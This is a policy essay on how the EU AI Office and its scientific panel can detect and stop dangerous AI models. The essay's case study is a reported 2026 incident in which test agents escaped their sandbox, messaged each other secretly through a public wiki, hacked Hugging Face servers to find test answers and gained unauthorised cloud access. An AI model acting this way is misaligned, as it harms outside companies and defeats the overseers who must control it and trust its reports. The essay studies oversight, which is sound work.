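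That risk gives AI companies a motive to avoid a catastrophe that no fine could strengthen. Their managers and owners could die in a pandemic or lose everything if AI systems escaped human control. But each of them bears only a tiny share of the total harm, while the company keeps much of the profit from releasing first. A manager who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 may accept it for a large enough reward, much as people accept dangerous jobs. But the other people at risk have not agreed to it and receive none of the reward.

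## Whether the AI Office can learn of a danger in time

The AI Office can prevent a harm only if it learns of the danger while there is still time to act. It gets information from providers' notifications and Model Reports, can question providers or test models to learn more, and relies on providers to report accidents. In July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers took effect, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The months since then give the first evidence of how quickly the AI Office finds things out.

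### Asking the company

The European Commission can send a provider an information request under Article 91 at once, or the AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request.

A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission can set a short one in an urgent case.

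Requesting information from a company takes the AI Office little effort, but it can only reveal what the company already knows. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but it doesn't help the AI Office learn of a danger that the company has not noticed, or that one team has noticed but the people answering the request don't know about.

### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the European Commission check a provider's answers against the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. When investigating systemic risks, the Office does not have to request information first, which could save weeks.

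In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. Article 92 does not require a meeting, so the AI Office could presumably consult the Board in writing if it were in a hurry.

The AI Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the company about its own tests and safeguards. With or without this dialogue, the European Commission adopts a decision requesting access to the model. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the decision must specify the technical means of access, the components the testers need, and the conditions, including a time limit. It can also set minimum technical standards, such as how fast the model must respond. Without such standards, a company could technically comply while giving the testers a connection too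 slow to be useful.

The access can go much further than a customer's and include the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Testers may inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees.

Access to a model's weights matters when testing for dangerous abilities. A customer can use the model only with the company's safeguards in place, and may find that it refuses every question about pathogens. Testers who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing and find out how much dangerous information it can provide, as a thief could with a stolen copy.

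The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train its next model to do well on them.

If the Commission wants independent experts to do the testing, it normally finds them through an open call, and it can keep a standing list to avoid a new call for each model. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel as experts. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, any earlier evaluations the expert carried out for the Commission, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout the evaluation.

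The provider can object to an expert chosen to test its model, but it has to give reasons, and the regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers them.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had removed some of the usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the models off the internet. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

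OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in Europe, also took part. Hugging Face's forensic analysis, as summarized by The Decoder, found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

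On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Meta later reported that its models had done something similar.

None of these attacks is known to have caused irreversible harm. But they help us judge whether the AI Office could learn of a danger in time, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of when it could have known what its models were doing.

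| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
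| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before telling the public. OpenAI only made the connection on 20 July, so the Commission could have had at most about a day's notice. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI informed the Commission but not Parliament.

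The attack on Hugging Face was over by 20 July, so notifying the Commission faster would not have stopped it. The delay occurred inside OpenAI. The agents' messages had caused an outage in early July, but the managers who dealt with it did not know what the other team had seen in May. If the Commission had asked OpenAI in June whether its agents were under control, those managers might have answered honestly but incorrectly.

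An evaluation could have missed the problem too, if testers had given a single copy of the model easier tasks. The agents behaved worst when they were stuck on a very hard problem, had a lot of computing time and could share what they found. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

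The AI Office can also learn of a danger from people outside the company's management. Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were involved. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. If someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the trouble in late May had contacted the AI Office, the office would have known about it more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

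### The duty to report serious incidents

Under Article 55, providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, which run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
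| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These deadlines are reasonable for an accident that is already over but slow for a harm that is still growing. If a model had helped someone start an epidemic in which cases doubled every three days, cases would grow about tenfold in the ten days a company has to report a death. Doctors would probably have noticed the outbreak by then, but they might not know that somebody had made the pathogen, or how.

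A bigger weakness is that the reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of its models' role. OpenAI became aware on 20 July, so under the Code it had until 25 July to report. It seems to have met that deadline comfortably, but ten weeks after the first warning sign. A company that monitors its models poorly will find out late, and can then report late without missing a deadline. The AI Office might be able to punish it for the poor monitoring, but only afterwards.

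Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the attack probably did not have to be reported, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released and that its provider therefore had to report serious incidents.

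A released model was involved partly by chance. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for saying nothing to the AI Office. Yet a company's newest and most capable model is usually one it has not released, and OpenAI's research model drove most of the attack.

The Act's definition of a serious incident could leave out other warnings. It covers events that lead to death or serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. If a model escaped from its test environment and the company caught it before it attacked anyone, that might not count, even though it would be among the most useful warnings for an authority trying to prevent a catastrophe.

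A case that became public in September shows how much is left to the company's judgment. OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, to leave each other messages. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

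The other case was an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public library of software. Outside researchers, who had no duty to look for it, revealed it to the public about four months later, on 11 September. The AI Office knew of the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. OpenAI may therefore have broken no rule.

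### How the Commission responded

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, and it sent the first formal information requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv later that week. According to Euractiv's report, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 providers received requests, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

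Cornelißen reports that these requests went mostly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, so they were not mainly a response to the break-ins. He also reports that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers that it was "high time" to "get their house in order".

By 9 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety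 practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

No formal evaluation, requested measure or fine has followed. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office will have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

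By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing two of the strongest models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This does not appear to have been an Article 92 evaluation, but it was progress, because the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled earlier in the year to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days. The requests about the attacks came 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, and 58 days after that, the Commission was still studying the answers.

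That comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission. It had no power to compel an answer until 2 August, and it was learning from informal talks throughout. OpenAI had also already shut down the research model, so nobody was in immediate danger. The dates show how long the AI Office takes to investigate an incident that is over. It has not yet had to respond to an emergency, and it might move much faster in one.

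### Who would do the work

In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Next Web reported in July that the unit evaluating the most capable models had 36 people.

If 15 companies have systemic-risk models, the unit's 36 people come to fewer than two and a half per company. They have to run evaluations, read Model Reports, follow up incidents and study replies to information requests. With only five such companies, the unit has about seven people for each, which is workable for routine supervision but leaves few to spare when several companies have an incident in the same month, as happened in July.

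A small team can still find out a lot if it has good access. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and published a 91-page report, according to Platformer. OpenAI let them in voluntarily. Under Article 92, the Commission could demand similar access for its own experts and fine a company that refused.

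The Commission may have trouble finding such experts, though. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of those who do have worked with the companies that develop them. Under the regulation, the Commission has to take into account whether an expert had a contract with a provider in the past year, although such a contract does not automatically exclude the expert. Applying this rule strictly could rule out some of the people best able to do the job, but if the Commission were lenient, a company could argue that a competitor's partner was examining its secrets.

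### Which dangers leave enough time

Nobody knows how long an evaluation under Article 92 would take, because the AI Office has not announced one. Suppose the Office needs three days to consult the Board, gives the company a week to provide access, tests the model for three weeks and spends four days writing up the results. The evaluation would then take five weeks. If the Office first sends an information request, gives the company two weeks to respond and spends two weeks reviewing the answer, the total is nine weeks.

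Five or even nine weeks is fast enough for a danger that builds up slowly. If models are gradually becoming harder to monitor, for example, the AI Office can ask several companies about it, compare their answers and test a few models before the problem becomes acute.

It could also be fast enough for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, if the AI Office starts before release. The provider often notifies the AI Office months before launch, but the finished model may exist for only the last few weeks before launch. The AI Office would have to prepare its tests and have its experts ready while the model is still being trained, and perhaps test an unfinished version first, if the Act lets it demand access to one.

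If an evaluation starts after release, harm can occur while it is under way. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that someone uses the model to start an epidemic. The chance is then about 4.9% over five weeks and about 8.6% over nine. An evaluation would still be worth doing, since the danger would otherwise continue, but it would come too late to prevent any harm done before it finished.

An evaluation comes too late if the model's weights have already been published or stolen. A report five days after the company discovers a theft may help the police, but the thief already has the model.

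The warning signs of loss of control began long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack itself took only two and a half days, too little time for any authority to send a request, read the answer and organize a test. But if OpenAI had told the AI Office on 26 May that its agents were getting onto the internet without permission, and the Commission had already had its powers, a five-week evaluation would have ended on 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A nine-week evaluation would have ended on 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced what had happened.

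## What a qualified alert from the scientific panel can set off

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, so the Office does not have to notice every danger itself. An alert requires the Office to decide, normally within two weeks, whether to use its powers, but it does not itself stop a model.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work at universities, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organizations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Other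 members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, who both co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules, including national quotas. Each EU country gets one to three members if suitable candidates apply, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Before the selection, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticized these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted people with direct experience of testing such models. Every EU country got a seat, but the Commission gave 11 of the 12 places open to other nationalities to people from countries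 such as Canada, the United States and China.

During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare their jobs, advisory work and research funding from the past five years, along with their investments and any relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations.

Past work for an AI company does not disqualify anyone from the panel. Zenner defends this because many of the best researchers have had grants or testing contracts from the industry, and he thinks the panel only needs enough members without such ties. He seems right, since a panel with no experience of frontier models would struggle to judge them. But a company trying to discredit an alert would probably start with the declarations of interest of the people who wrote it.

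### From a suspicion to an alert

Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. Article 90, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

An alert on the Article 51 ground could identify a provider that has not told the Commission about a very large training run, or a model below the computing threshold that is as capable as those above it. The Commission could then designate the model as having systemic risk, and its provider would have to do the safety work in Article 55, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Such an alert would add nothing for the leading companies' models that are already classified this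 way.

An alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It can also contain anything else the panel considers relevant, including information that members have gathered themselves.

The panel then votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all 60 members, which is 31 votes, so if only 40 members respond, more than three-quarters of them have to agree. The panel's rules of procedure can make voting easier by allowing a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline.

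An earlier draft of the regulation required a qualified majority, which is harder to reach than a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that this was too strict for a warning that does not by itself change a model's legal status. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) argued for a simple majority to avoid deadlock and long deliberations, and the Commission adopted that rule.

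If the vote succeeds, the panel sends the alert through a secure online channel, where it can later correct or withdraw it.

### What the AI Office has to do

The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks of receiving the complete version. It decides whether to take any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93, the mildest of which is a request for information. If it takes none, it closes the alert.

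Under Article 90, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but does not have to. The AI Office must first inform the AI Board but doesn't need its approval, so the Board's infrequent meetings should not delay the assessment. The rapporteur, the panel member leading the work, and two other members then advise the Commission on the measures.

The two-week deadline is less strict than it looks. The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask.

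The Commission could also have used the same powers without an alert. An alert mainly adds the experts' judgment and a deadline for responding to it. It also puts pressure on officials, who would have a lot to explain if they closed an alert backed by 31 leading experts and a catastrophe followed.

Secrecy reduces that pressure. The European Commission's regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish items such as members' declarations and the panel's opinions, but not alerts. The Future of Life Institute had asked for alerts to be published without the names of the models or companies, along with a summary of each decision by the AI Office. The final text requires neither. It also doesn't require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses to ask a company for information on the panel's behalf.

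### Whether an alert should pause a release

Lawmakers could have made an alert automatically pause a model's release until the AI Office had tested the model. In the example from the case for licensing, a delay did 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model did 1,000. On those numbers, a pause for a test that catches half of dangerous models is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.2%. A majority of the panel would probably vote for an alert only if they thought the chance was higher than that.

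An automatic pause would have drawbacks, though. A company could lose months of sales over a suspicion it had never had a chance to answer, and it would have a strong motive to pressure individual panel members. Members might also hesitate to vote for an alert if they knew it would stop a launch. If people already used the model, pausing it would be more disruptive than delaying its release would have been. A short pause that applied only before release, with a quick right of reply, would avoid most of these problems. Under the current rules, only a Commission decision can hold a model back, and the Commission can issue urgent orders to do this without an alert.

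### How the panel can get information from a company

Only a third of the panel's members, or 20 of the 60, need to support a request for the Commission to demand documents from a company. The rapporteur for one of the panel's tasks must make the request and explain why the panel needs the information and why it is not asking for more than it needs.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the company's trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company an information request.

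Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see the documents the company sends back. This protects trade secrets, but it makes an alert harder to pass. If the main evidence is in those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed have to come from members who have not read them. The rapporteur could describe the findings in general terms, but the other members would have to trust that description.

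The panel also depends on the AI Office, the body it is supposed to warn, which makes an alert that the Office doesn't want harder to prepare. The Office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Members working on their own initiative would need the Commission or the secretariat to appoint a rapporteur before they could ask for a company's documents. They would also be unpaid, because the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

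### Which dangers count as concrete

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel does not have to prove that a model is dangerous or wait until it has hurt someone. Tests showing that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would easily meet the standard.

The words "concrete identifiable risk" are more restrictive. A narrow reading would require the panel to say what could go wrong, how, and with which model. Loss of control is hard to describe that way. For example, the reported difficulty of monitoring new models could be one of the most important warning signs of the year, but it is a trend across several companies, while an alert has to concern a particular model. The trend also does not point to a particular accident.

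The article can also be read more broadly. It refers to a risk, not a harm, so the panel might only need to show that one model can hide its reasoning from its developer's monitors, without predicting what the model would do next. This reading suits irreversible harm better, because nobody has seen such a catastrophe and experts can only describe it in outline. The panel can also send the AI Office ordinary advice about a general trend, but the two-week deadline for alerts does not apply to advice.

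### What members can know about unreleased models

Panel members can test any released model themselves, read what its developer publishes about it, and talk to other researchers. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organize a hearing with outside experts and companies. The hearing's conclusions must be public, so it is a poor place to discuss secrets.

The scientific panel can examine a model most thoroughly if its developer publishes the weights, but an alert based on those tests would come too late for a recall. If the developer keeps the weights private, an order could still stop the model, but the panel would know much less about it.

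For a model still in development, panel members depend on what the company tells the AI Office and what the Office passes on. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. If it does not, the panel could not issue an alert about such a model. Panel member Maarten Herbosch has argued that companies may not have to report future incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which case the panel might first learn of the next one from the news.

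### How long an alert could take

The regulation sets no deadline for the panel's own work, and its members have other jobs. If they need a week to write an alert and another to vote on it, the AI Office uses its full two weeks, and an evaluation takes five weeks, as in the earlier example, the process takes nine weeks in total. If the panel first needs documents from a company, that might add five weeks, with one spent finding 20 supporters, two waiting for the AI Office and two waiting for the company.

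| Step | Panel already has the evidence | Panel first needs documents |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the documents | none | 5 weeks |
| Writing the alert and voting | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Decision by the AI Office | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Evaluation of the model | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Total | 9 weeks | 14 weeks |

At the 1% weekly chance of an epidemic assumed earlier, the risk over fourteen weeks would be about 13%.

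Both the panel and the AI Office could move much faster. With a silence procedure, members might approve a short alert in two or three days, and the AI Office could respond the same afternoon. In an emergency, though, a member would do better to phone the AI Office, which could act at once without an alert. The formal procedure is better suited to slower disagreements, such as when members have worried about a model for months and think the AI Office is not taking them seriously.

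### What the panel has done so far

The panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen on 9 October 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The members discussed the incidents in which companies had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what new models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable ones.

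Since then the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This useful work did not need an alert, because the AI Office was already looking into the incidents and only needed help deciding what to ask.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November in Brussels, almost six months after its appointment, with some members joining online. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. The members then discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and other social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

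No qualified alert is on record as of early December 2026, though the panel could have sent one confidentially, since the regulation does not require publication. The lack of a public alert about the summer's incidents is not a sign of failure, because the AI Office learned of the main ones from the companies. An alert would matter more for a danger that the AI Office had missed or was reluctant to pursue, and the panel has not yet faced such a case in public.

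## Whether the Commission can stop a model before it does harm

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. Regnier was describing Article 93 of the AI Act, which works best against a model already on sale. Since 10 August the Commission has also had an urgent power to keep a model off the market, but it needs some evidence that the provider has broken the Act to use it.

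### What the Commission can request or order

The table sets out the three kinds of request in Article 93 and the urgent power in Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

| Power | What the Commission needs first | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Request to comply | Grounds to think that the provider is not meeting Article 53 or 54 | Documentation, a copyright policy or a representative in the EU |
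| Request to reduce a risk | An evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Safeguards |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall | A case that the step is "necessary and appropriate" | Limits on the model's availability |
| Interim measure | Urgency, and a first look at the evidence that points to a breach | Urgent steps, including keeping the model off the market |

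The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means no longer supplying it, and recalling it means getting back or disabling the copies that customers already have. The same meanings presumably apply to models. A restriction is milder, and Cornelißen suggests it could mean that some versions or functions of a model are unavailable in the EU.

A "request" under Article 93 sounds voluntary, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

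Oddly, Article 93 requires the Commission to finish an evaluation, which took five weeks in the earlier example, before it requests a particular safeguard, but not before it requests the model's withdrawal. In practice the Commission would need good evidence for a withdrawal too, because a court could ask why a milder step was not enough. Still, an official who wants a safeguard quickly could tell the company that the alternative is a withdrawal request, and the company might then offer the safeguard as a binding commitment.

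Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. If the matter is urgent on health, safety or other public-interest grounds, the authority can act first but must hear the company soon afterwards. So the Commission could request a withdrawal within days of learning about a danger.

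Withdrawals and recalls only make sense once a company has supplied the model to somebody. The Commission could argue that it can "restrict" a model's availability before the first sale, but Article 93 does not settle this.

### Urgent orders

Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on a first look. Keeping a model off the market is only an example in the regulation, so the Commission could also order something narrower, such as cutting a model's internet access during tests.

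Interim measures also fill a gap in Article 93. A request to comply under that article does not cover the safety duties in Article 55, but the Commission can order interim measures over a breach of any rule in the Act. Suppose the AI Office learns a week before a launch that a company has skipped its tests for biological risks. The office has no time to evaluate the model itself, but the missing tests are evidence of a breach of Article 55, so the Commission could order the company to postpone the launch until it has done them.

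A single paragraph sets out the Commission's power to order interim measures, and it leaves much unspecified. Under the Digital Services Act, interim measures last for a set period that the Commission can renew. The AI regulation sets no such limit. It allows interim measures "before opening proceedings" but does not provide for new ones afterwards, when the Commission may know more. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for ignoring a request under Article 93, but it does not mention interim measures. A company that defied them could therefore argue that the Commission can fine it only for the original breach. The Commission could guard against this by making a request under Article 93 at the same time as it orders the measures.

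### Whether the urgent power would survive in court

A company that received an urgent order could also argue that the Commission had no right to create the power. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act, but the Commission adopted the implementing regulation itself, after a favorable opinion from a committee of national representatives. It relied on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation's stated subject covers those two matters, and none of its recitals mentions interim measures.

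Under the EU treaties, an implementing act can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to it. In 2014, in a case Parliament brought over a network of job agencies, the Court of Justice tested this by asking whether the Commission's rules were necessary or appropriate for carrying out the law without supplementing or amending it. A company would argue that the power to ban a product is more than a detail, and could point out that lawmakers wrote the equivalent power into the Digital Services Act itself but left it out of the AI Act.

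The Commission would have a good precedent in the 1980 *Camera Care* case, where the Court held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the competition regulation of the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that without such measures, the Commission's final decisions might come too late to have any effect. That reasoning fits AI models well, since a company that published a model's weights in 2027 could not take them back if it were fined in 2029.

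But four years later the Court annulled an interim order against Ford because the Commission could not have included the same order in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act end in a fine, not a ban, so the Commission would probably have to argue that an interim measure protects its power to restrict a model under Article 93.

It is hard to predict whether a court would uphold such an order, but even if the company eventually won, the order could hold the model back during the months in which the AI Office tests it. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. To have it suspended, the company would have to persuade a judge that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the court ruled, and EU judges usually treat lost sales as reparable because money can make up for them.

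### How close this comes to a licence

An interim measure resembles the veto that US senators were discussing in September, because the company can go ahead if the authority does nothing.

The Commission therefore has to know about the danger before launch. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which would help if it started early enough. But a company that signed the Code of Practice may wait until the day of release to hand over its Model Report.

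An urgent order does have one advantage over a licence, which is that it delays only the models that the Commission decides to stop. In the example from the case for licensing, releasing every model at once was worth 4.95, and making every model wait for a test was worth 3.95 + 5*q*, where *q* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches. If the Commission instead stops a share *s* of the dangerous models before release and leaves the safe ones alone, the result is worth

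4.95 + 5*s*.

The two systems are equally good when *s* = *q* − 0.2. If a licensing authority's test would catch half of the dangerous models, the Commission would do as well by stopping 30% of them. If the test would catch all of them, the Commission would have to stop 80%. This favours urgent orders as long as the AI Office can test models before companies launch them. If it usually learns that a model is dangerous only after release, *s* is close to zero and a licence with a decent test is much better.

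The Commission also has to point to a breach, whereas a licensing authority could refuse a model because it was not convinced the model was safe. Article 55 narrows this difference by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks. If tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen and the provider plans to release it without safeguards, the Commission can say the provider has broken that duty.

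The Commission would find it harder to stop a model if the company had run every test experts know how to run, found nothing and written an honest report. Some officials may still suspect that the tests missed something, but without evidence of a breach they could not use an interim measure. They could try a request to restrict the model under Article 93, which does not expressly require a breach, but it would be difficult to show that a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" based on a suspicion. Supporters of licensing worry about this case most, because tests of a new kind of model may well be worse than anyone realizes.

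### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission can use these powers only if the AI Act applies to the model. It is unclear whether the Act applies to unreleased models, which have caused most of this year's trouble. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. On 18 September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

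Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Article 2(8)'s exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. But OpenAI could argue that its models' escape was an accident and not that kind of test, because it had tried to keep them away from real systems.

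Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that companies keep in-house and never release to the public. Andrš thinks this is especially important for AI systems that develop their own successors, because companies often use such systems internally.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) finds that the most persuasive legal argument for covering internal use depends on the difference between a model and a system. The Act applies to AI systems that a company "puts into service", including for its own use in the EU. Staff usually use a system that combines a model with other software, such as a coding agent that can run programs. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. So if engineers in Dublin use a coding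 agent that their company built on its own model, the duties for general-purpose models would apply to that model.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover a simple internal tool built on a weak model but not the company's most capable model.

The case against coverage starts from Article 2(1), which applies the Act to systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only if the company places them on the market. Both phrases appear in the same sentence, so lawmakers may have deliberately left out "puts into service" for models. Recital 97 also exempts models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo's best argument for coverage relies on a recital, and he acknowledges elsewhere in his paper that a recital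 can help to interpret a law but cannot override it.

The Commission's guidelines count internal use only if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model that answers customers' emails behind the scenes would probably count. A model that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model might also count, since the company could not offer the new product as soon without it, but whether that makes it "essential" is open to argument.

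A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly and compares it with the EU's law on chemicals. Under that law, work with less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions counts as scientific research, while scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product development. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but not a powerful model that a company uses to build its next product.

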